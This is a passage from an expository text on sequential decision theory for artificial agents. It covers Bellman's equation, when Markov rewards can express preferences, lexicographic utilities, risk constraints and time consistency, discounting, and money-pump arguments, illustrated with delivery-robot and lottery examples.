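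A robot that planned only the first delivery would take the fast route, because a certain delivery is better than a 90 percent chance of one. Counting both parcels reverses the choice:

Fast: 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 6

Slow: 0.9 × 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9

The example shows only that the robot has to look ahead. It isn't an argument against goals, because a robot with the goal "deliver both parcels" would also take the slow route, which has an 81 percent chance of success compared with 20 percent for the fast one.

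Goals and utilities give different answers when delivering one parcel is worth something. Compare two other plans:

| Plan | Chance of delivering both | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Both parcels with probability 0.5, otherwise neither | 0.5 | 5 |
| The first for certain, the second with probability 0.4 | 0.4 | 7 |

The joint goal favors the first plan and expected value favors the second. The joint goal is right if the parcels are two halves of a machine that is useless without both. If they are going to different people, the joint goal gives no credit for the parcel that is certain to arrive. A designer could also treat the deliveries as two soft goals worth 5 each, which gives the same totals as the utilities.

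Decisions can also interact through timing and location. Pollock's *Against Optimality* describes a delivery vehicle with a fairly low battery. If each decision is made separately, the best choices may be to recharge before delivering a package and to use the cheapest charging station. But if that station is across town, where other errands would keep the vehicle all afternoon, it may be better to deliver the package first or to pay more at a nearer station.

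In another of Pollock's examples, a one-ton truck has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. Carrying both at once might damage the springs but may still be better than any other single trip. Two trips could be better still, but an agent that compares only single trips would never consider them. Pollock concludes that agents should choose among plans, and that an action is rational because it belongs to a good plan.

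### Backward induction

Comparing every course of action quickly becomes impossible. A robot that chooses between two actions in each of 20 states, at each of 10 steps, has 2²⁰⁰ possible policies, or about 10⁶⁰. Backward induction avoids listing them by starting with the last decision and working back to the first.

Before the second delivery, the robot can expect 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 if its battery is charged and 0.2 × 5 = 1 if it is drained. These are the values of the two states. To make its first decision, the robot adds them to what it expects from the first parcel:

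Fast: 5 + 1 = 6

Slow: 4.5 + 4.5 = 9

The battery charge is worth 3.5 to the owner only because of what the robot can do with it. The fast route gains 0.5 on the first parcel but loses charge worth 3.5, so it is worse by 3.

The value of a state also depends on the choices available there. Suppose a drained robot could recharge, which lowers utility by 1, and then have a 70 percent chance of delivering the second parcel. Recharging would be worth 0.7 × 5 − 1 = 2.5, which is better than the expected value of 1 from continuing. The drained state would then be worth 2.5, and the fast route 7.5.

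Bellman's equation states the same reasoning for any Markov decision process:

V(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + γ(P(s₁ | s, a)V(s₁) + … + P(sₖ | s, a)V(sₖ))]

Here V(s) is the value of state s, r(s, a) is the reward the agent expects from taking action a in that state, and P(sᵢ | s, a) is the chance that the action leads to state sᵢ. The discount factor γ is 1 if later rewards count in full. The best action maximizes the expression in brackets. For the robot with 20 states, the planner evaluates two actions in each state at each of 10 steps, which is only 400 calculations.

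The equation also works when there is no last step. Suppose a robot earns 1 a day if it drives gently, with a 5 percent chance of breaking down for good each day. Driving hard earns 1.2 a day but raises the chance to 10 percent. The value V of a working robot that always drives gently satisfies

V = 1 + 0.95V

which gives V = 20. For a robot that always drives hard, V = 1.2 + 0.9V, which gives only 12. Judged one day at a time, driving hard looks better. In larger problems, a planner can start with a guess for every state and recalculate until the values stop changing.

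In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues note that every Markov decision process has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and involves no random choices. Dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes backward induction, can find it. But this requires that the agent's utility can be split into rewards for individual steps, and people don't always judge a course of action that way.

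### When utility can be paid out step by step

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected sum of a numerical reward. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which preferences it holds for.

They begin with preferences among lotteries over histories, where a history is a sequence of transitions and each transition is an observation followed by an action. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history h has a utility u(h). A designer can then always pay it out in steps, by making the reward for each transition t equal to the change in utility:

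r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t is history h followed by t. The rewards along a history add up to its utility minus the utility of the empty history. But each reward may depend on the whole history so far, and the number of possible histories grows very quickly with length. With 10 possible transitions at each step, there are 100,000 histories of length five.

A Markov reward depends only on the latest transition. For Markov rewards to be enough, preferences have to satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires every transition t to have a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 for which

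[1/(1 + γ(t)) : t·A, γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) : B] ∼ [1/(1 + γ(t)) : t·B, γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) : A]

for any two lotteries over histories, A and B.

The axiom is easiest to understand when γ(t) is 1, because both sides are then coin tosses. Suppose t is an hour's drive, A is a concert and B is a film. One toss gives either the drive followed by the concert, or the film immediately. The other gives either the drive followed by the film, or the concert immediately. The drive is equally likely in both tosses, and the axiom requires the person not to care whether it delays the concert or the film.

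In terms of utilities, the axiom is

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)(u(A) − u(B))

Putting t first can therefore shrink or remove the difference between A and B, but can't reverse it. Someone who prefers pizza to salad, but prefers salad after a lunch of pizza, violates the axiom if t is that lunch.

Bowling and colleagues' Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a utility function u whose expected value reproduces the preferences, a reward r(t) for each transition and a discount γ(t) for each transition, with

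u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

and a utility of 0 for the empty history. One direction has a short proof. If B is the empty history, the previous equation becomes u(t·A) − u(t) = γ(t)u(A), so r(t) is simply the utility of t on its own. Bowling and colleagues also provide a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

The discount is part of the preferences here, and it can differ between transitions. If it is 0 for a transition, nothing afterward matters, as when a game ends. A designer who picks a discount factor to make the mathematics easier is therefore also making a claim about what the agent should want. Abel and colleagues point out in *Three Dogmas* that using a Markov reward commits the designer to all five axioms.

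Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, use a weaker condition called memorylessness. For any transition t and any lotteries L and M over what follows it,

t·L ≽ t·M exactly when L ≽ M

Together with the four basic axioms, this gives almost the same formula:

u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h)

The multiplier m(t), however, can be any positive number, including one greater than 1. For example, a bonus that doubles a player's points for the rest of a game has a multiplier of 2. The designer needs two numbers for each transition instead of one for each history.

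Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also consider stronger conditions. Under one, every multiplier is 1, so the utility of a history is the sum of its rewards. Under another, utility depends only on the first and last states and equals the change in some function of the state between them. An ordinary goal is an example of this second case, where the function is 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere.

One argument for memorylessness is that a state containing everything needed to predict the future should also contain everything needed to compare possible futures. But predicting and valuing can require different information. A record of which rocks a rover has sampled may not be needed to predict whether its drill will work, but it is needed to judge the value of the next sample, which may be lower if the rover already has a similar one.

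### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Suppose a robot has to keep going around a block of grid squares, either clockwise or counterclockwise. DeepMind (2021) uses this task to illustrate the limits of Markov rewards. If a Markov reward makes both directions optimal, the clockwise and counterclockwise moves must both be best in every square. A robot that goes clockwise from one square and counterclockwise from the next is therefore also optimal, even though it only moves back and forth between the two squares.

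*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule that a Markov reward can make a set of policies exactly the optimal ones only if the set consists of all policies that choose from the best actions in each state. So any mixture of two optimal policies must also be optimal, and no Markov reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

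The result comes from Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. One of their examples is the task "always move in the same direction". An even simpler one has two states and two actions, and the agent has to choose each action in exactly one of the states. For example, someone may want fish for one meal today and meat for the other, in either order. Suppose the rewards are a for fish at lunch, b for meat at lunch, c for fish at dinner and d for meat at dinner:

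| Lunch | Dinner | Total reward | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | Meat | a + d | Yes |
| Meat | Fish | b + c | Yes |
| Fish | Fish | a + c | No |
| Meat | Meat | b + d | No |

The totals for the two acceptable plans add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the totals for the other two. So the acceptable plans can't both be better than both of the others, whatever the rewards are.

The answer can depend on how strictly the designer defines success. If the person only wants fish at least once, a reward of 1 for fish and 0 for meat gives fish twice a score of 2, fish once a score of 1 in either order, and meat twice a score of 0. That is enough if every acceptable plan only has to score higher than every unacceptable one. But if the three acceptable plans must score equally, fish and meat must earn the same reward at each meal, so meat twice gets that score too.

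Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. They used it to test random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward function, so the problem isn't limited to specially constructed examples. A suitable reward function was less likely to exist when the acceptable policies differed more from each other.

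They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where the agent will operate may therefore be unable to write the reward function in advance.

Bowling and colleagues explain examples like the two meals as violations of their fifth axiom. The person prefers meat for dinner after fish for lunch, and fish for dinner after meat for lunch. If they prefer one of the dinners on its own, one of the lunches reverses that preference, and no discount from 0 to 1 can do that.

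### Adding memory to the state

Designers usually fix this by including the relevant part of the past in the state. If the state at dinner includes what the person had for lunch, the designer can give a reward of 1 for a different dinner and 0 for the same one. For the circling robot, the state only has to include its first direction, which at most doubles the number of states after the first move. The designer can then penalize any move in the other direction.

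Scoring the joint goal of delivering both parcels also requires memory, because the second delivery counts only if the first succeeded. Classical planners already have this memory because their states record where each parcel is. If each parcel is instead worth 5 on its own, the reward for the second doesn't depend on the first.

Some tasks require the agent to remember a number. Under GUBS, the criterion that adds a constant K for success to a utility u(C) of the total cost C, the best action can depend on how much the agent has already spent. Freire and Delgado therefore add the cost so far to the state. An action that costs c then earns

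u(C + c) − u(C)

and reaching the goal earns K. For a successful run with costs c₀, c₁ and c₂, the rewards are

[u(c₀) − u(0)] + [u(c₀ + c₁) − u(c₀)] + [u(c₀ + c₁ + c₂) − u(c₀ + c₁)] + K

Everything cancels except u(c₀ + c₁ + c₂) − u(0) + K. Since u(0) is the same for every run, maximizing the expected sum of these rewards is the same as maximizing the original utility. The designer has changed only the timing of the rewards.

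With u(C) = e^(−0.01C), the first 50 units of cost earn −0.39 and the next 50 earn only −0.24. This affects how much risk the agent should take. Suppose K is 2 and the agent can choose between a safe route that always succeeds at a cost of 100 and a quick route that succeeds 80 percent of the time at a cost of 10, with no further costs if it fails. If the agent has spent nothing so far, the expected utilities are

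Safe: e^(−1) + 2 ≈ 2.37

Quick: e^(−0.1) + 0.8 × 2 ≈ 2.50

If it has already spent 200, they are

Safe: e^(−3) + 2 ≈ 2.05

Quick: e^(−2.1) + 0.8 × 2 ≈ 1.72

The agent should take the quick route if it has spent less than about 29, and the safe route if it has spent more. A policy that depended only on the agent's location would get one of these cases wrong.

Remembering past cost makes problems larger, and Freire and colleagues point out that an optimal policy under GUBS may not even have a finite description. An exponential utility function guarantees a finite one, because past cost then matters only up to a threshold.

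A designer would like to know the least an agent has to remember. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives this from the preferences themselves, whereas modelers usually choose in advance what to track, such as wealth or past consumption. Two histories can share an entry in memory if they meet three conditions:

1. They end in the same physical state.
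2. The agent is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, as long as it is the same plan.
3. They remain equivalent after any further step that is the same for both.

A robot that makes 10 delivery attempts can have 1,024 possible records of success and failure. If only the number of successes matters, and the records don't affect what the robot can do next, it needs to distinguish just 11 cases. If the order of successes also matters, it may have to remember much more.

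Haskell proves that this grouping is the smallest that lets the agent evaluate plans recursively. If the grouping also determines which actions are available, and some technical conditions hold, Bellman's equation works on the enlarged state and leads to a policy that is optimal for the full history. Under further conditions, Haskell separates the memory into beliefs and tastes. A bad fall might change a hiker's beliefs by making them expect more accidents, while a large meal changes their taste for more food.

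The results apply to problems with a fixed number of steps and assume dynamic consistency, meaning that an agent's preferences change with its history only in ways its earlier plans already allow for.

The agent doesn't always have to calculate its own rewards. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to cases where a designer observes more than the agent does and supplies the reward. The designer of the circling robot could keep track of its direction and reward it accordingly. But if the robot couldn't remember its direction, it might still be unable to determine which way to go next.

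### Infinitely bad outcomes

Memory doesn't help with violations of continuity, which can occur in a single choice. Suppose one outcome is so bad that no benefit could justify any chance of it. For an agent that prefers a good day to an ordinary day and an ordinary day to this disaster, continuity requires some probability p for which

[p : good day, 1 − p : disaster] ∼ ordinary day

If p is less than 1, the gamble includes some chance of disaster, so the agent prefers the ordinary day. If p is 1, the gamble is just the good day, which the agent prefers to the ordinary day, so no value of p makes the agent indifferent.

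Hausner proved in 1954 that an agent whose preferences violate continuity can still maximize expected utility if utility is a list of numbers in order of priority. If the agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, each outcome has such a list. The agent averages the lists of each option's possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and compares the averages number by number, using later numbers only to break ties. If the preferences also satisfy continuity, a single number is enough.

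Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extend this to sequences of events. Under memorylessness, the utility of an event e followed by a sequence h is

u(e·h) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(h)

where u and r are now lists and Γ(e) is a matrix. The matrix can carry value from a higher priority into a lower one but never the reverse, so later events can't upset the order of priorities. If e ends the process, Γ(e) is zero.

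Hausner's theorem doesn't specify how long the list has to be. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough when there is one infinitely bad outcome and preferences among safe outcomes are continuous. A safe outcome has a utility of (0, u′), where u′ is its ordinary utility, and the infinitely bad outcome has (−1, 0). The agent first minimizes the chance of the infinitely bad outcome and then compares ordinary utility.

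Suppose a robot has three routes, and every crossing on the way has a 10 percent chance of disaster:

| Route | Crossings | Ordinary utility if safe | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | (−0.10, 0.9) |
| Y | 2 | 100 | (−0.19, 81) |
| Z | 1 | 10 | (−0.10, 9) |

The robot rejects Y because it is more dangerous, and prefers Z to X because they are equally safe. Rewards that the robot collects before a disaster don't count, since every history that ends in disaster has the same utility.

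Optimal policies keep some useful properties without continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that the agent can still choose the best action in each state using the values of the states that follow, though each value is now a list of numbers instead of a single number. The agent never needs to randomize, and a single policy can be optimal from every starting state. In constrained problems, where an agent must keep an average cost below a limit, the agent may need to randomize, and there may be no single policy that is optimal from every starting state.

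However, the proof assumes that every diagonal entry of Γ(e), which acts like a discount factor, is below 1. In the safety-first case, the first entry is exactly 1 because a disaster tomorrow is as bad as one today, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the case that motivates it. If the number of steps is fixed and the state includes the time left, backward induction still finds an optimal policy.

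Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that situations where objectives can't be traded off may be uncommon. They add that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. For example, with the three routes above, an ordinary penalty of more than 800 for a disaster leads to the same choice.

### Plans that can always be extended

To use Bellman's equation, the designer must have described everything the agent might do. Pollock argues that this is unrealistic for an agent like a planetary rover, which keeps learning about its surroundings and acquiring new goals. Such an agent has to make small plans for particular purposes, and Pollock claims that no small plan is optimal.

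In Pollock's example, an office robot has to copy a document and deliver it to either of two offices. Suppose delivering it to office 1 is worth 10, delivering it to office 2 is worth 8, and recharging the battery is worth 5. Delivering to office 1 is worth more than delivering to office 2, but less than delivering to office 2 and then recharging, which is worth 13. Delivering to office 1 and then recharging is worth 15, but a longer plan for office 2 could be worth even more. If a plan is rational only when no competing plan has a higher expected value, the robot can never rationally adopt any plan.

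Pollock rejects the objection that unrelated tasks don't belong in the comparison. He replies that the best plan for the gold and silver also combines two separate deliveries, so a rule against combining tasks would exclude it.

A better reply is to compare plans that cover the rest of the agent's existence, which Pollock calls universal plans, because nothing can be added to them. Bellman's equation in effect makes this comparison, since the value it gives each action includes the value of the best way to continue. If the agent can recharge after either delivery, the delivery to office 1 has a total value of 10 + 5 = 15 and the delivery to office 2 has 8 + 5 = 13. Further tasks that are available either way raise both totals equally, so office 1 remains the better choice.

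Pollock replies that no real agent could find a universal plan. An agent that distinguishes just 300 yes-or-no features of its situation would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰. Pollock accepts that a few carefully chosen features might be enough for a mail-delivery robot, but not for a good planetary explorer.

This is a strong objection to computing a perfect policy, but a weaker one to using such a policy as a standard. Another of Pollock's examples shows that an optimal plan can be easy to find even when there are far too many situations to list. There are 300 blocks on a table, and removing one earns $100. Pressing a block's button costs $2 and always removes the block, unless the block is greasy, in which case pressing the button works only 10 percent of the time. On average, half the blocks are greasy. The agent has 300 chances to press a button and can pay $1 between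 presses to look at the table.

The best plan is to press every button once and never look. A first press has a 55 percent chance of working, so it earns $53 on average. A block that remains after a press must be greasy, so pressing its button again would earn only $8. People find this plan quickly, and an agent can be sure it is optimal without working out what to do in every situation that other plans could lead to.

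Some problems have no optimal plan, however much the agent can compute. Suppose a prize is worth 1 − 1/n if the agent collects it on day n. Waiting another day always increases the prize, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. So every plan to collect it is worse than some other plan. Discounting solves this problem. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, for example, the agent should collect the prize on day 4. But this is a good reason to discount only if the agent cares less about later rewards.

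Pollock would have agents stop looking for optimal plans and keep improving the ones they have. The agent's master plan M combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. The agent should make a change C whenever this raises the expected value of the master plan:

EV(M with change C) − EV(M) > 0

Suppose filling a robot truck's tank is worth 30, and the truck plans to do so at a station that charges 12. It then finds a station that charges 9. Adding a second visit would lower the master plan's value from 18 to 9, because the truck can fill its tank only once. Replacing the old visit with the new one raises the value to 21. Unlike Simon's house seller, who stops at the first satisfactory offer, this agent keeps replacing good plans with better ones while it has time.

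The rule still uses expected utility to evaluate the whole course of action, but it doesn't require the agent to compare every possible course. The agent can miss improvements that require several changes at once. In the gold and silver example, the truck has to drop one plan and add two others to switch from one trip to two. Pollock allows such combined changes and tentatively suggests that the agent find them by assuming that the values of separate plans add up, looking for cases where they don't, and repairing the plans that interfere with each other. In the two-parcel example, the agent would have to notice that the fast route leaves too little charge for the second delivery.

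## Keeping later choices consistent with earlier ones

An agent that makes several choices can abandon its own plan halfway through. Suppose the delivery robot's owner wants the cheapest policy with at most a 5 percent risk of failure. On half of its trips, the robot meets a closed door and must choose between a safe detour that costs 10 and a free shortcut that fails 10 percent of the time. On the other trips, nothing can go wrong. Planning ahead, the robot chooses the shortcut, because the overall risk is 0.5 × 10 percent = 5 percent. But once it is at the closed door, the shortcut's risk is 10 percent, so if it applies the same rule again, it has to take the detour.

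The robot knew it might meet a closed door, so it hasn't learned anything unexpected. The rule violates dynamic consistency, the property that an agent still prefers its planned action when it reaches a later choice.

A fixed loss for failure avoids the problem. If failure costs D, the shortcut is better in advance when

0.5 × 0.1 × D < 0.5 × 10

and better at the door when

0.1 × D < 10

Both are true exactly when D is below 100. The chance of reaching the door multiplies both sides, so it doesn't affect the choice. The same holds for any agent that maximizes expected utility, as long as its utility function doesn't change.

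### Limits on risk

A limit can also rule out the better option in advance and then allow it on arrival. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, used such a case to show that limits can violate the principle behind Bellman's equation, that an optimal policy remains optimal from every state it leads to. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, analyze the example. A process ends up in one of three modes and stays there:

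| Mode | Earnings per step | Share of time in bad states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | 20% |
| 2 | $10 | 5% |
| 3 | $20 | 10% |

The process goes straight to mode 1 with probability 0.5. Otherwise, the agent chooses between modes 2 and 3. The process spends 20 percent of its time in bad states in mode 1, 5 percent in mode 2 and 10 percent in mode 3, and the expected share must not exceed 12.5 percent. Before the process starts, a plan to choose mode 2 meets this limit exactly (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 5 = 12.5), while a plan to choose mode 3 exceeds it at 15 percent. But once the agent reaches the choice, mode 3 is within the limit at 10 percent, so the agent would want to switch to it. If a fixed cost for each step in a bad state replaced the limit, mode 3 would be better both in advance and at the choice for any cost below $200.

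One fix is to adjust the limit as the agent proceeds. Chong and colleagues calculate that mode 1 uses up enough of the allowance to leave only 5 percent for the agent's choice, which makes mode 2 correct at both times. The robot's trips without a closed door use none of the allowance, so the limit at the door is 10 percent and the robot can take the shortcut as planned.

*A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) turns this idea into a general method. The state includes the agent's remaining risk allowance, and before each chance event the agent decides how much allowance it will have after each possible result. A version of Bellman's equation then applies to this larger state, and the agent never has a reason to abandon its plan.

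The plan it keeps may still be a strange one. Chow and Pavone apply their method to an example from Chong and colleagues about someone with a 10 percent chance of winning a lottery, who wants to keep the risk of bankruptcy to 30 percent:

| Result | Choice | Satisfaction | Risk of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Squander | 50 | 100% |
| Win | Save | 30 | 5% |
| Lose | Squander | 20 | 40% |
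| Lose | Save | 10 | 20% |

By Chow and Pavone's numbers, squandering after a win and saving after a loss has a bankruptcy risk of only 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28 percent and an average satisfaction of 14. Saving in both cases, which they give as the best policy, has an average of 12. The limit allows certain bankruptcy after a win because winning was so unlikely. No fixed penalty for bankruptcy would lead to this policy, because squandering after a win is worthwhile only if the penalty is less than about 21, and saving after a loss only if it is more than 50.

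Haviv's solution requires every possible run to meet the limit. In the lottery example, this makes the person save no matter what happens. But in Haviv's example it leaves no acceptable policy, because half of the runs end in mode 1, where the share of 20 percent breaks the limit. Chong and colleagues therefore recommend limiting only what the agent's decisions control. The agent can't prevent mode 1, so the limit should apply only to modes 2 and 3, and mode 3 is then the right choice both in advance and on arrival.

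These repairs lead to different choices, so a designer has to decide what the limit was for. If the robot's owner can tolerate five failures per hundred trips, the robot should keep its allowance and take the shortcut. If a 10 percent risk is unacceptable on any occasion, the robot should plan on the detour from the start.

Limits on variance can make an agent waste resources on purpose. In another of Chow and Pavone's examples, the first stage of a task uses either 0 or 10 units of a resource, with equal probability, and the second stage uses 10. The total is then 10 or 20, which has a variance of 25. If the variance has to be lower than that, the agent can plan to use 20 units in the second stage whenever the first used none. The total is then always 20 and the variance is zero, but the agent wastes 10 units half the time.

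### Discounting and changes of mind

Plans can also fall apart when there is no risk, if the agent discounts later rewards in a way that doesn't fit together over time. Suppose a farm robot can pick a crop on day 10, when it is worth 10, or on day 12, when it is riper and worth 15. Under hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists often use to describe human impatience, one simple formula divides each reward by 1 plus the delay in days:

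| Today | Value of picking on day 10 | Value of picking on day 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 | 15/13 ≈ 1.15 |
| Day 7 | 10/4 = 2.5 | 15/6 = 2.5 |
| Day 10 | 10/1 = 10 | 15/3 = 5 |

On day 0 the robot plans to wait for the riper crop. By day 7 it is indifferent, and on day 10 it picks the crop early. With a constant discount factor of 0.9 per day, it would stick to its plan to wait. Two more days of waiting always multiply a reward by 0.81, and 0.81 × 15 = 12.15 is more than the 10 for picking early, whether the early harvest is ten days away or today.

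The economist Robert Strotz proved in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956) that this constant rate is the only safe one if the discount depends on nothing but the delay. Let d(t) be the weight the agent gives to a reward t days away. As time passes, the delays to two rewards shrink by the same number of days. For the agent's preference between them never to reverse, whatever their sizes, the relative weight of the two days has to stay the same. For rewards one day apart, this means

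d(t + 1)/d(t) = γ for every t

so d(t) = γᵗd(0), which is exponential discounting. The result doesn't cover discounts tied to the calendar. Someone who gives half weight to everything after December 31, no matter when they are deciding, has no reason to change their plans.

Strotz also described what an agent can do if it knows it will change its mind. It can bind itself in advance, for example by locking the barn until day 12. If that isn't possible, it can choose the best plan among those it will actually follow. The farm robot should then expect to pick the crop on day 10 and plan for that, for example by booking the truck for that day.

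### Going around in a circle

An agent can end up paying for nothing if it compares options by counting goals. Suppose the delivery robot has three routes, A, B and C, and ranks them by three goals:

| Goal | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A | B | C |
| Saving charge | B | C | A |
| Quiet | C | A | B |

The robot prefers whichever of two routes does better on more goals. A beats B on speed and quiet, B beats C on speed and charge, and C beats A on charge and quiet, so its preferences form a cycle. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) cites a similar example from 1954 as one of several ways such preferences can arise. If the robot has reserved route A, it would pay a small fee to switch to C, another to switch to B, and a third to switch back to A. It would then have paid three fees for the route it started with.

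The cycle comes from comparing the routes in pairs. If each goal were either met or unmet, the robot could count how many goals each route meets. Ranking the routes by these totals could never produce a cycle, and neither could ranking them by a weighted sum of scores.

Philosophers call such a scheme a money pump, and they use it to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. Gustafsson's version of the argument depends on these premises:

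1. The agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and its preferences stay the same throughout.
2. Some fee is small enough that the agent would still rather have A and pay the fee than have B.
3. The agent knows in advance every offer it will receive.
4. Only the options that are still available matter to a choice. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability.
5. The agent predicts its own later choices and takes them into account.
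6. If preferences lead an otherwise rational agent to pay for something that it knew it could keep for free, those preferences are irrational.

The simple scheme above fails against an agent with foresight. The robot can predict that if it holds B, it will pay to return to A. Switching from C to B would therefore leave it with A minus a fee, which is presumably worse than C, so it switches from A to C and stops there. The post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes this objection to the standard version.

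*Money-Pump Arguments* gives another version that works even if the agent looks ahead. The agent has A and receives up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the process:

1. Pay a fee and keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

The agent would accept the third offer, because it prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave it with C, and it prefers B, so it would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer would then leave it with B, and it prefers paying to keep A, so it pays. It could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers, but it knows it wouldn't refuse the last one. If small changes in money don't alter its preferences, a longer series of offers can make it pay any amount.

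The robot can lose out even if nobody makes it these offers. If it reconsiders its route at every junction and always compares the current route with just one other, it could use up its battery turning around.

### Whether consistency requires expected utility

Many preferences without cycles still don't fit any utility function. In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), the economist Peter Hammond argued that most of these also fail a test of consistency when an agent has to act on them in a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events in the order they occur.

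In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 experiments, for example, most people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but most also preferred a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000 (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026, *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*). Like the Allais choices, these violate the independence axiom, because the second pair of options is the first with every chance of winning divided by four.

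The two choices can be combined into one game. With a probability of 75 percent, the game ends immediately and the player gets nothing. Otherwise, the player chooses between $3,000 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $4,000. Before the game starts, planning to gamble gives a 20 percent chance of $4,000, and planning to take the certain amount gives a 25 percent chance of $3,000. Someone with the usual preferences plans to gamble but takes the $3,000 on reaching the choice.

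If the players foresee this, they may pay to prevent it. They might pay someone $10 in advance to commit them to the gamble, even though they could gamble for free by following their plan.

Hammond assumes that an agent has some acceptable choice in every decision tree, and that its choice depends only on the lotteries over outcomes that the tree makes available, not on the order of choices and chance events. He also assumes that when the agent reaches a later choice, it acts as it would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem. In the example, the agent must then choose the same way between the certain $3,000 and the gamble as between the two smaller chances. Hammond proved that these assumptions imply a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence. If the ranking is also continuous, the agent maximizes expected utility.

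Mark Machina, another economist, rejected the assumption that an agent should treat the rest of the tree as a new problem. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty* (1989), he gave the example of a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin than give it outright to either child. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then asks for another toss, pointing out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat. She replies that he has already had his chance.

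By the same reasoning, players who have just survived a 75 percent chance of getting nothing can take that risk into account. They still treat the gamble as part of a 20 percent chance of $4,000, so they choose it as planned and don't need to pay anyone to commit them. They would still take the $3,000 if offered the same choice without the earlier risk. Chow and Pavone's agent similarly keeps a record of its remaining risk allowance.

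The mother's case is easier to accept than the player's. A treat that Abigail won fairly is a different outcome from one she got through favoritism, so a utility function can assign them different values as long as outcomes include how the treat was awarded. It is less clear why a risk that didn't materialize should affect how much someone wants $3,000. Gustafsson adds that Machina shows only that earlier choices can change how good the current options are, and that this doesn't justify giving weight to something the agent could have chosen earlier but didn't.

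In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen defended a different way to keep the plan. A resolute agent adopts the plan it considers best at the start and carries it out, even if it would choose differently when facing the later choice on its own. McClennen's players gamble because they decided to at the start, whereas Machina's players want to gamble when the time comes because they count the earlier risk. Judged by their original preferences, McClennen's players do better than players who pay $10 for a commitment.

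It is hard to explain why a past decision should bind someone who would now rather have the $3,000. Gustafsson thinks it shouldn't, and argues that only what is still achievable matters. Resoluteness is at least easy to arrange in an artificial agent, because a designer can calculate a policy in advance and have the agent follow it without reconsidering. It is harder if the agent has to replan after something unforeseen, because the designer then has to specify which of its earlier commitments still count.

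### Incomplete preferences

Hammond's assumptions also rule out incomplete preferences, like those of the person who couldn't decide between the village apartment and the city one, even after a €10 change in rent. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) calls this a preferential gap.

A simple money pump can exploit the gap. The person has the village apartment at the normal rent and swaps it for the city apartment, which seems no worse. They then swap the city apartment for the village one at €10 above the normal rent, which also seems no worse. They end up with the apartment they started with, at a higher rent.

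But they don't have to make either swap. Thornley proposes a rule that prevents the loss by forbidding any choice worse than an option turned down earlier. After giving up the village apartment at the normal rent, the person refuses to take it back for €10 more and stays in the city.

Thornley proves that this rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows all the offers in advance, and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent turns down an option X only if something it could still get is no worse than X. At the next choice, the rule excludes only options worse than X. The rule could make the agent act against its preferences only if an allowed option were worse than an excluded one. But the excluded option is worse than X, so by transitivity the allowed option would be too, and the rule would have excluded it.

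Gustafsson argues that incomplete preferences are irrational all the same, and designed a longer money pump to show it. The person again has the village apartment at the normal rent, and taking any of these options ends the process:

1. Keep the village apartment at €10 extra, or wait.
2. Keep the village apartment at €20 extra, or wait.
3. Take the city apartment at the normal rent, or wait.
4. Keep the village apartment at the normal rent, or take the city apartment at €10 extra.

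Gustafsson assumes that people shouldn't wait if waiting could leave them with something worse than what they can have now and couldn't leave them with anything better. At the last step, the person has no preference and might choose either apartment. Waiting at step 3 could therefore leave them paying €10 extra for the city apartment, and couldn't get them anything they prefer to having it at the normal rent, so they would take it. This means that at step 2 they are choosing between the village apartment at €20 extra and the city apartment, and might choose either. Waiting at step 1 is therefore also a risk, so they pay the €10 extra, although they could have kept the apartment without paying extra.

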